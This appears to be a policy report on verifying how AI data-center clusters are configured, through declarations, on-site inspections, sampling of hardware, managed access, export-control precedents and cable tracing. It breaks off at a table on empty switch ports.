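# Physical inspection, surveillance and sealed enclosures for verifying how AI clusters are configured

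## What a cluster's configuration is and why it might be verified

An AI cluster is a group of computers wired together closely enough to work on a single computation. Companies train and run large AI models on such clusters, the biggest of which hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A cluster's configuration, also called its topology, consists of its chips, the links between them and the links to the outside. Several proposed AI rules depend on this configuration. For instance, a government might limit how many chips one developer may join together, or excuse small clusters from detailed reporting. Either rule would require someone other than the owner to find out what the owner has built.

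*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Existing rules on AI rely on developers' reports about themselves, which the Board says do not replace outside oversight. Unlike an algorithm, hardware is physical, so an outside inspector can count racks, follow a cable or put a seal on a door.

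### From chip to campus

The basic part of an AI cluster is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI needs. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. A server puts several accelerators in one case with ordinary processors, storage and network cards. Each server in NVIDIA's *Networking Logical Architecture*, a current design for business customers, holds eight GPUs.

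In denser systems, each server is a flat tray that slides into a rack, the tall cabinet that holds data center equipment. In NVIDIA's reference design for the DGX SuperPOD, a cluster built to a standard plan, each tray carries four GPUs and two ordinary processors (NVIDIA, 2025). A rack holds eighteen of these trays, for a total of 72 GPUs, and nine more trays of switches, which pass data between chips. According to Williams, in *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, one such rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts. The chips in a rack work together so closely that NVIDIA describes the successor, the Vera Rubin rack, as a single rack-sized accelerator.

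Builders make larger clusters by repeating a block called the scalable unit, whose size depends on the design. In the SuperPOD design, a unit is eight racks with 576 GPUs, and sixteen units give 9,216 GPUs in 128 racks. In the design with eight-GPU servers, a unit is four servers, while NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture*, written for another line of products, defines it as a single rack. An owner who declares "four scalable units" could therefore mean 128 GPUs or 2,304, so an outsider needs to know which design the owner followed.

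The units stand in rows in a data hall, a large room with its own power and cooling. A data center has one or more halls, and a campus is a site with several data center buildings. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes a "superpod" of 9,600 chips. Google Cloud can connect 134,000 of the same chips within one data center, and more than a million across several sites into one training cluster. Because a cluster can span several sites, its extent is not obvious from looking at one building.

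### Copper, fiber and separate networks

Inside a rack, the fast links are copper. LightCounting, a market research firm, counted 5,184 copper cables in the 72-GPU rack, and Williams put their total length at two miles. Copper links don't need equipment to turn electrical signals into light, which saves about 20 kilowatts in this rack. The cables come bundled in cartridges at the back, and the trays plug into the cartridges blind, so technicians don't make these connections one at a time.

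At such speeds copper works only over short distances, so builders mostly use optical fiber between racks. Fiber can cross a hall or run to another building, but it needs a transceiver at each end to convert the signal. For a cluster of 576 GPUs, NVIDIA lists 2,304 cables in the network that joins the GPUs across racks and another 822 in the network for storage and users. These figures exclude the management cables and the copper inside the racks.

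A cluster's networks are separate because they do different work. AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* distinguishes four: a very fast one between accelerators (the compute network), one for storage, one for managing the machines, and one through which users reach the cluster. In NVIDIA's SuperPOD design, these networks run at very different speeds.

| Connection | Speed in each direction |
|---|---|
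| Copper links inside a rack (NVLink) | 7,200 gigabits per second for each GPU |
| Compute network between racks (InfiniBand) | 400 gigabits per second for each GPU |
| Storage network | 100 gigabits per second for each GPU |
| Management network | 1 gigabit per second for each port |
| Uplink to the owner's other networks | at least 200 gigabits per second for the whole cluster |

Separate networks can share cables. In the SuperPOD, storage and user traffic run through the same Ethernet switches, and software settings keep them apart.

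Engineers also classify traffic by direction. East-west traffic moves between machines inside the data center, and north-south traffic crosses its edge. Manufacturers define that edge differently. Cisco puts it around the cluster, so any traffic to an external system is north-south. NVIDIA's "north-south" network likewise carries data to storage that may be a few racks away, so a cable with that label on a plan may never leave the building. A declaration about outside links therefore has to specify which edge is meant.

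The designer largely decides how much bandwidth crosses the cluster's edge. The recommended minimum for the SuperPOD is two links of 100 gigabits per second each. NVIDIA's 576-GPU cluster for business customers has 144 links to the owner's network, with a combined speed of at least 14,400 gigabits per second. Both are ordinary products, but a rule that assumed a low-bandwidth uplink would allow only the first.

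### Why the links matter

A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers spread the work across many chips. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works through different examples. Each group then calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections with one number for each of the model's parameters. The groups average their gradients, apply the same correction and begin again. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) identify these frequent exchanges as a source of heavy, bursty east-west traffic, which is traffic between machines inside the data center.

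A rough calculation shows how much a slow link would delay training. Suppose two scalable units of 576 GPUs each train a copy of a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter. Each exchange between them moves about two terabytes each way. This takes roughly 0.07 seconds over the compute network, with 576 links of 400 gigabits per second, and 80 seconds over the recommended minimum uplink. If the run needs 100,000 updates, the exchanges take about two hours in total over the compute network and about 93 days over the uplink.

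For this reason the number of chips joined at high bandwidth bounds the size of a training run. The upper limit is simple to write down:

operations in a run ≤ number of joined chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

NVIDIA rates a Blackwell-generation GPU at 10 petaflops, or 10^16 operations per second, in the low-precision number format it offers for training. At that rate, a cluster of 128 such GPUs could perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A developer would need nearly 1,160 of them to reach 10^26 in the same time, and more in practice, since no cluster sustains its rated speed.

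The bound is less firm than the formula implies. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that training methods which need less communication are improving, and that developers have a strong interest in combining clusters at different sites. If such a method cut the traffic a hundredfold, the 93 days in the example would shrink to less than one. Google's million-chip cluster suggests that the largest developers already plan for more than one site, though with far better links than a minimal uplink. An inspector therefore needs to establish both how many chips have fast links to one another and how much data can pass between them and everything else. The second will probably matter more as methods improve.

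### What a verified configuration is for

Rules on training have tended to depend on how much computation is used. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such a report is accurate only if it covers every chip used in the run. A developer could report accurately on 5,000 chips but leave out another 5,000 in the next hall, and so report only half the computation. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting and treat it as a central reason to establish which devices belong to a cluster.

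A complete list makes stricter bookkeeping possible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof monitoring devices attached to AI chips, and describes how an owner could account for every job so that the jobs add up to the data center's total capacity. The configuration supplies that total. Showing what the chips computed takes other evidence, and the configuration covers only the sites that outsiders know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for hidden data centers as a separate task.

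Verifying a cluster's configuration could also support a cap on cluster size. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that, if the risks were high enough, authorities might want to stop unauthorized parties from assembling large training clusters, either by confining chips to fixed sets with little bandwidth to the outside or by limiting how many chips may connect. Advances in low-communication training would undermine this use more than any other, because the cap restrains a developer only as long as separate small clusters cannot do the work of one large one.

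Other uses benefit the owner. Petrie and colleagues point out that owners who can show that their chips sit in small clusters, with limited bandwidth to the outside, might be exempt from proving in detail what they run on them. They reason that determined wrongdoers can always get some unmonitored computing power, so close control of small clusters achieves little. This seems the most politically attractive use, because it spares universities and small companies an intrusive regime and gives them a reason to cooperate with a fairly cheap check.

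The last use concerns export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to certain countries, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that buyers have diverted chips there on a large scale. Petrie and colleagues note that a data center operator could answer suspicion by showing that all the devices bought for a facility are networked together in it. The exact wiring hardly matters for this purpose, as long as every chip on the invoice is there.

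### Provers, Verifiers and the fear of being caught

The Prover is the party that owns or runs the cluster and makes claims about it. The Verifier is the party that checks those claims, and might be another state, an international body or a domestic regulator. An honest Prover benefits from a good check because it lets other parties believe a true claim they would otherwise doubt. But an honest Prover also has reasons to limit what inspectors see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information.

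The design of the checks depends on what kind of dishonest Prover the Verifier expects. A covert adversary, as cryptographers use the term, cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught. An open attacker does not mind being seen, and might expel the inspectors, cut the seals and use the chips as it likes.

The difference comes out in a simple model. Let *G* be what the Prover gains from cheating undetected, *L* what it loses if caught, and *p* the probability of being caught. Cheating is a losing bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which happens when

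*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a company would lose nineteen times as much from discovery as it could gain from a violation, any chance of detection above 5 percent should deter it. A Verifier can reach that threshold with quite imperfect checks. Repeating the checks also raises the chance of detection. If each of twenty independent inspections has a 5 percent chance of exposing the same violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. For the open attacker, *L* is close to zero and the threshold approaches 100 percent. Detection then doesn't deter the attacker, so the Verifier must rely on physical barriers or on chips that stop working when tampered with.

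A covert adversary could still try to avoid the test by refusing an inspection. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation, and that others could presume it hides a substantive one, as already happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This keeps *L* high for Provers who would rather refuse an inspection than lie.

One weakness of the model is that it depends on the Prover's own estimates of *p* and *L*, and a Prover who expects other governments to ignore an ambiguous finding will estimate *L* low. States may also expect a very large *G* from a decisive lead in AI. For this reason, Baker and colleagues set the standard that verification between states should work even against a state determined to conceal its violations. Such a state is still a covert adversary, but it can spend far more on concealment than a company can, and it may stop hiding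 its violations if *G* is large enough. Calling a Prover a covert adversary is therefore an assumption about its incentives, which a Verifier should revisit as those incentives change.

### Four claims about a 16-server cluster

Suppose a company declares a small cluster of 16 servers with eight GPUs each, or 128 GPUs. The servers form two groups of eight. Each group has its own compute switches, no compute cable joins the groups, and one pair of 100-gigabit links leads outside. If the company follows NVIDIA's pattern for such servers, they have 256 connections to the compute network, 32 to the network for storage and users, and 96 for management. Even a cluster this small has 384 connections to examine at the servers alone. The declaration contains four claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other three are true.

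**Membership** is the claim that the cluster contains the declared chips and no others. This claim can be false even if every cable runs as the plan shows, no undeclared link leads out, and nobody has altered anything since the last inspection. For example, if one server has held a faster GPU than the declared model since installation, the cluster can perform more computation than its owner has admitted.

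**Wiring** is the claim that the chips link to one another as declared. In this case all 128 GPUs match the list, but cables have joined the two groups' compute switches from the start. The owner has one machine of 128 GPUs where the declaration shows two of 64, and the ceiling on a single training run has doubled. (Some switches can change such a pattern in software, without anyone touching a cable.)

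**Isolation** is the claim that no undeclared link leads outside the cluster. This claim can be false even when the chips are the right ones and the links among them follow the plan. For example, an extra fiber may always have run from a compute switch to the building next door. The 16 servers could then be part of a much larger cluster, and an inspector who examined only the servers and the cables between them would find nothing wrong.

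**Constancy** is the claim that nothing has changed since the last check. Suppose inspectors visit on March 1 and June 1 and find the chips, wiring and outside links correct both times, but in April the owner connected the two groups with cables, trained a model and then removed the cables. The claims about membership, wiring and isolation were true at both inspections, but each describes only a single moment. Constancy covers the three months in between, and the inspectors have no evidence about that period unless something monitored the cluster while they were away.

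A single violation can make several claims false. A seventeenth server plugged into a spare switch port would falsify the claims about membership and wiring, and also the claim about constancy if it was added after an inspection. This gives the Verifier several chances to notice the violation. The policy determines which claims need the strongest evidence. A cap on cluster size depends mostly on wiring and isolation, whereas a Prover who wants to show that no chips have been diverted mainly needs evidence of membership, and of constancy for as long as the assurance is supposed to last.

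Taken literally, a claim of constancy would become false in any large cluster within days. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians are always replacing parts. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement of broken hardware among the open problems. A workable claim is that nothing has changed except what the Prover has recorded and the Verifier has had a chance to examine. Every repair then calls for a small inspection, because a replacement chip keeps the membership claim true only if it is the chip the Prover says it is.

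## On-site inspection: counting, identifying and sampling hardware

Outside inspectors compare the hardware in a data center with what its owner has declared. This needs little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that countries could begin inspecting data centers immediately, while secure reporting devices on the chips were at least two years away. The main obstacle is political, because the owner and its government have to let the inspectors in.

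A thorough inspection begins before anyone arrives and can end in a laboratory.

| Step | What happens | Claims it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The owner lists its hardware and rooms | None alone, but it fixes what inspectors will compare |
| Access | Inspectors walk the site with the floor plan | Membership |
| Counting | Inspectors count racks, trays and accelerators | Membership |
| Identification | Inspectors match chips to a register | Membership, and partly constancy |
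| Power accounting | Inspectors compare electricity use with the declared chips | Membership, roughly |
| Opening servers | Inspectors look inside a random sample | Membership, and partly isolation |
| X-ray and teardown | A laboratory examines a few devices | Membership, and partly isolation |

Wiring doesn't appear in the last column because cable checks are a separate job, and none of these steps involves following a cable from end to end.

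### From the declaration to the laboratory

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, starts from an itemized list of the material at each facility. The list gives the material's type, quantity, form and exact location, and any changes since the last report. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes that data center owners confidentially submit a similar inventory of chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, network hardware and cooling. Krawec considers this hard to carry out for now because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

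One site's list is more useful when inspectors can compare it with lists from other sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest a central register of each AI chip's owner and location, which owners would update at every sale. Setting it up would be laborious because millions of these chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips would be easier to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

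Inspectors also need to see the rooms that supposedly contain no chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts several nuclear practices for this. Inspectors compare the building with its declared floor plan, search the rooms listed as empty of chips, and watch the exits during the count so that no one removes chips. The exits need watching because counting is slow. At ten seconds per tray, one person would need more than six hours to count the 2,304 server trays in a 128-rack SuperPOD, the large NVIDIA design.

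Even then, the inspector has counted only trays, and gets the figure of 9,216 GPUs by multiplying by four, assuming that every tray holds what the owner declared. Counting the 16 servers in the example cluster takes a few minutes, but the total of 128 GPUs depends on the same assumption.

Inspectors can match chip identifiers against the register in two directions. They can pick random entries from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips. A missing chip suggests diversion. They can also pick chips in the hall and look them up in the register. An unlisted chip suggests hidden capacity. Baker includes both checks. An inspector who worked only from the register could find every listed chip and never learn about unlisted ones. Enforcing export controls mostly requires the first check, while enforcing a cap on cluster size mostly requires the second. Baker also suggests that sites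 hold chips for a minimum period after delivery, so that an operator cannot explain every missing chip by saying it was recently shipped elsewhere.

How reliable a match is depends on the identifier. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers are not robust against an adversary. They prefer a secret key stored inside the chip or a "physical unclonable function", a kind of fingerprint created by tiny differences in manufacturing. Many AI chips already have some form of secure identity, though it is unclear how well it would resist a determined state. When the identifiers match those from an earlier visit, inspectors learn that the same chips were present on both dates, but not whether they stayed there in between.

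Inspectors can check the count inexpensively by estimating how much electricity the declared chips should use and comparing the estimate with the meter reading. At 120 kilowatts per rack, 128 racks draw about 15.4 megawatts before cooling. If the estimate is accurate to within 5 percent, the margin of error is about 0.77 megawatts, enough to run six more racks holding 432 GPUs in total. A reading above the declared maximum means that something undeclared is using power, but a reading below it doesn't rule out undeclared hardware, because some of the declared chips may have been idle.

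Scher and Thiergart add that the estimate becomes difficult when a building mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary computers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers facility-level monitoring ready for coarse detection, but notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. An unexpected meter reading therefore justifies searching further but is weak grounds for an accusation.

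*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) compares inspections of different depths. A visual check disturbs almost nothing, so inspectors could apply it to most of a data center, but it catches only blatant violations. Opening a server takes it out of service but exposes undeclared parts, such as extra hard drives or a hidden transmitter. A transmitter could break the cluster's isolation by sending data out without a cable.

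For a closer check, the laboratory X-rays a component and compares its interior with a reference known to be good, as the electronics industry already does to find counterfeit parts. The last step is a destructive teardown. MIRI's author is unsure whether inspectors or a skilled state would have the advantage at this level, and offers only the intuition that teardowns would change the owner's calculation. If inspectors can take hardware away, they have almost unlimited time to study it, and the owner has to guess what they might miss. Inspectors can also concentrate on parts that are cheap to replace and would be good places to hide something.

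### Routine, short-notice, challenge and resident inspection

The same inspection steps give different assurance depending on what prompts the visit. Routine inspections take place regularly at declared sites. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and that estimates of the number of large data centers worldwide ranged from 100 to 1,000, only some of them with advanced AI chips. A routine program for AI would therefore not have needed more visits than the nuclear one, though the number of sites has grown since.

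Short-notice inspections give the owner little time to prepare. The IAEA's original agreements provided for 24 hours' notice. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that widened inspectors' rights, grant access within two hours, or less in exceptional cases. For AI clusters, surprise adds more to checks of wiring and isolation than to a count of racks, because a technician can unplug a cable in seconds, while a rack weighs more than a tonne and takes time to move.

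A challenge inspection responds to a specific suspicion and may take inspectors to a site the owner never declared. In the earlier example of a fiber running to the building next door, only a challenge inspection would get them into that building. The nuclear record is discouraging. Baker explains that the IAEA's older agreements allow "special inspections", but that by convention the agency asks for one only when it already has credible evidence of a violation, so requests are rare. It did not ask for one in Syria after Israel bombed a building that news outlets suspected of holding a reactor.

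In three of the four countries where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, it was acting mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. A right to request challenge inspections probably achieves little unless the agreement sets a low threshold for using it and someone supplies leads.

Resident inspectors stay at the site permanently. The United States tried something similar with a Cray supercomputer in India. The two governments signed an agreement in 1987, after India settled for a less powerful model than it had requested (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). According to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), the machine went to a weather-forecasting center in New Delhi and remained under direct American security there until 1994. A permanent presence gives better evidence that nothing has changed than any series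 of visits does, but it is expensive and places foreigners beside sensitive equipment every day. A government might accept that at a handful of sites, but probably not at hundreds.

### How many devices to examine

Inspectors can open only a small share of the servers in a large cluster, so they need to know what a clean sample tells them about the rest. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the devices is altered. A device picked at random is then sound with probability 1 − *p*. If inspectors pick *n* devices independently, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case they find at least one altered device, so

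P(detect) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

MIRI applies this rule to data center hardware. Turned around, it gives the sample size for a chosen level of confidence:

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95 percent confidence and *p* = 1 percent, *n* is just over 298, so inspectors need 299 devices. If they examine 299 and find none altered, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent are altered, in the sense that if 1 percent or more were altered, a sample of this size would contain no altered devices less than 5 percent of the time.

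The formula does not depend on the size of the cluster, so a sample of 299 supports the same conclusion about 9,216 GPUs as about 100,000. This makes the method attractive for large sites. But 1 percent is 92 GPUs in the smaller cluster and 1,000 in the larger, so the number of altered devices that could escape notice grows with the cluster. This hardly matters for a limit on total computation, because an extra 1 percent of capacity changes little.

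Destructive teardowns are too expensive for samples of 299. With ten clean teardowns, inspectors can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only an altered share above about 26 percent. That is weak assurance about the cluster, but ten teardowns may still deter cheating. If 1 percent of the devices are altered, ten teardowns have a 9.6 percent chance of exposing at least one, well above the 5 percent that would deter the company in the earlier deterrence example. The Verifier therefore has to decide whether it wants to know the state of the hardware or only to deter cheating, which takes far fewer samples.

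The formula depends on some assumptions that are easy to miss in practice:

- **The examination always reveals an alteration.** If it succeeds only with probability *d*, then *p* in the formula becomes *d* × *p*. At *d* = 50 percent, inspectors need 598 devices where they needed 299. If a visual check can never reveal a certain kind of change, *d* is zero and no sample is large enough.
- **The devices are independent.** Someone who alters hardware may do it a whole server at a time. Inspectors who open 38 eight-GPU servers see 304 GPUs, but they have really drawn 38 samples. If 1 percent of the servers are altered, they have a 32 percent chance of finding one.
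- **The Verifier chooses at random, and the Prover cannot predict the choice.**

Baker applies the same reasoning to the whole world. The calculation uses a deliberately high estimate of 2.5 billion chips that could be used for a violation, and assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching it. From rough estimates, Baker concludes that the direct costs, as a share of the world economy, would be at most ten times those of IAEA inspections and might be lower.

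### One bad link among thousands

Sampling works well for counting chips because a violation usually needs many of them. A developer gains almost nothing from a single undeclared GPU, and the hundreds or thousands that would matter are hard to miss in a random sample. Sampling works less well for checking wiring or isolation claims, because a single cable can violate them and a sample could easily miss it.

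A cluster with 10,000 links would have about 1,800 GPUs by NVIDIA's cable counts. If exactly one link is bad and inspectors check 1,000 links at random, there is a 10 percent chance that the bad one is among them. To raise that chance to 95 percent, they would have to check 9,500 links. By contrast, inspectors who checked 1,000 devices at random would almost certainly find hardware alterations that affected 1 percent of the cluster.

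Even one compute link of 400 gigabits per second could be a serious problem, because it carries twice as much as the recommended minimum uplink for a SuperPOD. In the earlier example of two groups training a trillion-parameter model, it would cut each exchange from 80 seconds to 40. That is still slow, but the delay matters less for low-communication training.

Drawing the sample from the owner's list of cables is also a problem because an undeclared link is not on the list. Inspectors could trace every declared cable and still miss the extra one. They have to start from the ports where a cable could attach and the walls and floors through which one could leave. Inspectors can examine all of these places, and checks of cables and ports depend on their doing so, whereas checks of chips can rely on random sampling.

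### Managed access

Every step of a visit also exposes something the owner may have good reason to protect, such as its cluster layout, customer names or server designs. Managed access is the arms-control term for rules that let inspectors answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, the host of a challenge inspection may remove papers, cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If the host keeps something out of view, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation.

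Much of this would also work in a data center. Operators could switch off screens, cover customers' labels, escort the visitors and supply cameras that never leave the site. Inspectors don't need to see a model, its data or its code to count trays and read chip identifiers. Random sampling also helps, because a sample of 299 GPUs leaves 97 percent of a 9,216-GPU cluster unopened.

Opening and X-raying servers is more sensitive, because it exposes the manufacturer's designs as well as the owner's. As a compromise, a laboratory that both sides trust could compare each part with a reference and report only whether they match.

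The weak point of managed access is that the owner can withhold access. The 95 percent figure from a clean sample covers only the hardware that inspectors were free to choose, so if the owner can exclude even one row of racks, the sample supports no conclusion about that row. An agreement could let the owner delay access to a rack or hide what is on its screens, but the Verifier has to choose the racks.

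Baker is fairly optimistic that states could accept inspections on such terms. Nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But those governments already took the nuclear danger very seriously, and Baker thought in 2023 that states were probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI.

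### What checks on exported supercomputers found

The nearest precedent for inspecting AI clusters is the American effort to track supercomputers sold abroad. In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on safeguards for exports to countries that raised security concerns. A White House statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the safeguards included constant monitoring by security personnel and inspection of programs.

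The later American rules came close to regulating configuration. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* describes the standard conditions set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. The foreign user promised to get permission before upgrading the computer, or combining it with others, in any way that raised its performance. Remote use also required authorization. The user had to guard the machine around the clock, keep usage records for at least two years and admit American inspectors on short notice. The inspectors could examine the programs run on the machine, which is far more access than a configuration check requires and more than an AI company would readily accept.

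GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress, gives detailed figures on how well such checks worked. A November 1997 law required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second that American companies exported to 50 countries of concern. Agents, usually in pairs, recorded the serial number and location, looked for upgrades, asked who had remote access and noted whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. These checks tested what this report calls membership, constancy and isolation. In the first year, agents visited about a quarter of the machines.

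| Destination | Computers exported | Computers checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Lack of access explains most of the gap. China refused visits to 105 computers shipped before its June 1998 arrangement with the Commerce Department, and another 82 lacked the paperwork that the arrangement required. The department reported all 104 completed checks as favorable. That count excluded an unfinished check, which had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

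Access largely determined which 104 of the 390 machines the agents saw, so their results support no conclusion about the 190 unchecked computers in China. If the agents had chosen the 104 at random from all 390, a clean result would have supported the claim that fewer than about 3 percent were not where they should have been.

Five years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined checks on all kinds of goods with both civilian and military uses. Between 2000 and 2002, the Commerce Department checked 428 (about 6 percent) of the 7,680 export licenses it had approved for countries of concern. Officials rated 82 percent of the checks favorable, including 62 in which no agent had seen the item. A check of that kind has a *d* of zero in the sampling formula, so it adds nothing to the total. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics or telecommunications.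 About two-thirds still said that license conditions on computers were fairly easy to assess.

The consequences of failing a check were also mild. The company went on a confidential watch list but could still obtain licenses, and officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with one of these checks. In the deterrence model, both the probability of being caught and the loss from being caught were low. The Commerce Department objected that GAO had overstated the checks' role in ensuring compliance with license terms and underestimated their value for later licensing decisions. If the checks do play a smaller role in compliance than GAO said, that is also a reason not to treat a favorable check as strong evidence.

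Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, a State Department program that checks arms exports, as a robust precedent that has uncovered violations and could be adapted for AI hardware. GAO's figures on the Commerce Department's program are less encouraging. Ansari, writing in April 2026, finds that current American controls on AI chips assume it is possible to verify who uses the chips after sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

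Scale will make the problem harder. In 1999 the Commerce Department warned that checking every computer would become impossible as machines grew faster and cheaper, though GAO noted that it offered no supporting analysis. The department had made 104 visits in a year when exporters shipped 390 machines, and AI chips now number in the millions. Inspectors will have to rely on samples, so the right to choose which chips they see will matter more than the number of visits.

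## Checking cables and ports

To test the wiring claim, and much of the isolation claim, inspectors have to find out where the cables go.

### From the plan to the last empty port

The check starts from the owner's plan, which lists every cable by the two ports it joins. Inspectors then go through the servers, switches and patch panels (boards of sockets that connect one cable to another) and record every port, whether or not it holds a cable. They list the ports from the equipment itself because the plan would omit an undeclared cable.

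Next, inspectors trace each cable to its far end. They can follow it by hand, or unplug it, shine a light into one end and see where the light comes out. The light test is more reliable in a crowded tray, but it takes the link out of service. Some cables have more than two ends. Corning's *NVIDIA NVL72 GB200/GB300 Systems*, a cabling guide from a fiber manufacturer, includes splitter cables that divide one port between two devices, and trunks that hold 18 connections in a single jacket. In one large unit, trunks reduce the number of separate pieces from 3,456 to 200. Inspectors have fewer pieces to trace, but they still have to match all 18 connectors at each end of a trunk.

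Last, inspectors record empty ports and spare fiber, both of which are normal. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* advises owners who install fewer servers than a full unit holds to install all the switches, and the cables between them, anyway. An owner with 60 eight-GPU servers in a unit designed for 72 would therefore have 96 empty switch ports. Recording these ports lets inspectors notice if one holds a cable at the next visit. For fiber that the owner has laid but not connected, they record both ends.

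Counting occupied ports can miss wiring errors that tracing each cable would catch. *A3* (2020), which presents software for finding faults in data center networks, gives an example in which two cables connect the wrong pairs of devices. Each device still has the right number of cables, so a count alone would not reveal the error.

### Tools that engineers already use

Owners look for wiring mistakes for their own reasons, and they have automated much of the work. In *Jellyfish* (2011), a proposal for data centers with randomly chosen links, workers would connect cables from a computer-generated blueprint. A discovery protocol, with which neighboring devices identify themselves to each other, would then reveal any mistakes. *A High-Performance Design, Implementation, Deployment, and Evaluation of The Slim Fly Network* (2023) describes scripts that check a real cluster by comparing the planned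 list of links with the output of a standard command for mapping an InfiniBand network. The scripts identify misplaced, missing and broken links, give technicians instructions for correcting them, and can run before the cabling is finished.

Published error rates for cabling are hard to find. *Jellyfish* treats some mistakes as inevitable and *A3* calls them almost inevitable, but neither gives a rate. A Verifier needs one to know how many discrepancies to expect from an honest owner. If technicians misplaced one cable in a thousand, an honest owner's cluster with 18,000 cables would have about 18 errors. Trial inspections at cooperative sites could supply a baseline. Until then, a misplaced cable is a reason to ask for a correction and inspect again, but only weak evidence of cheating.

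The engineers' tools depend on reports from devices that the Prover runs, which is a telemetry problem. Some of the tools also compare only the shape of the network with the blueprint. Data center networks are highly symmetrical, so two servers can be swapped without changing the shape. This hardly matters to an engineer, but a Verifier wants to know which chips are connected, so inspectors have to record the identity of the device at each end of a cable.

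### Every link, or only those that cross a boundary

Inspectors can draw a cluster as a graph, with a point for each device and a line for each cable. Let *S* be the set of devices the owner has declared as one cluster. In a full check, inspectors verify every line that touches *S*. In a boundary check, they verify only the lines with exactly one end in *S*, called a cut in graph theory.

The newer SuperPOD design, published in April (NVIDIA, 2026), shows how much the two jobs differ in size. One scalable unit has 72 servers with eight GPUs each, or 576 GPUs. Leaf switches connect the servers, and spine switches connect the leaf switches. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists 576 cables between the servers and eight leaf switches, and another 576 between the leaf switches and four spine switches. A full check of the compute network therefore covers 1,152 cables, and the storage and management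 networks add more. At two minutes per cable, checking the compute network would take one person about 38 hours.

If the unit stands alone, none of those 1,152 cables crosses its boundary. The design has three kinds of connection to customer-provided equipment: a main uplink, a management uplink and a link to storage for users' files. NVIDIA does not specify how many cables each connection uses. If the owner used two for each, six would cross the boundary, and tracing them would take 12 minutes. The difference between the number of compute cables and the number of boundary cables grows with the cluster, because each GPU adds two compute cables. Sixteen units have 18,432 compute cables, while the number of uplinks depends only on how much outside bandwidth the owner wants.

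The 12-minute figure is a little misleading, because inspectors also have to establish that there is no seventh cable. In an open hall, they would have to look at all 2,304 ends of the compute cables and confirm that each cable stays inside the boundary, which is most of the work of a full check. The boundary check is quick only if the boundary is solid, as when the unit has its own room and inspectors can examine the walls, floor and ceiling and count what passes through.

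Empty ports also matter because undeclared links could use them. According to Corning, each of the 12 switches in this unit has 144 ports. The declared cables fill all 1,728 ports, so an extra compute link would have to replace a declared one or require another switch. Corning's guide also covers 16-rack units with 72 GPUs per rack, which leave many more ports empty. The table excludes the copper links inside the racks, and its numbers of empty ports are calculated from Corning's port counts.

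| Unit | GPUs | Compute cables inside | Compute cables crossing the boundary | Empty switch ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
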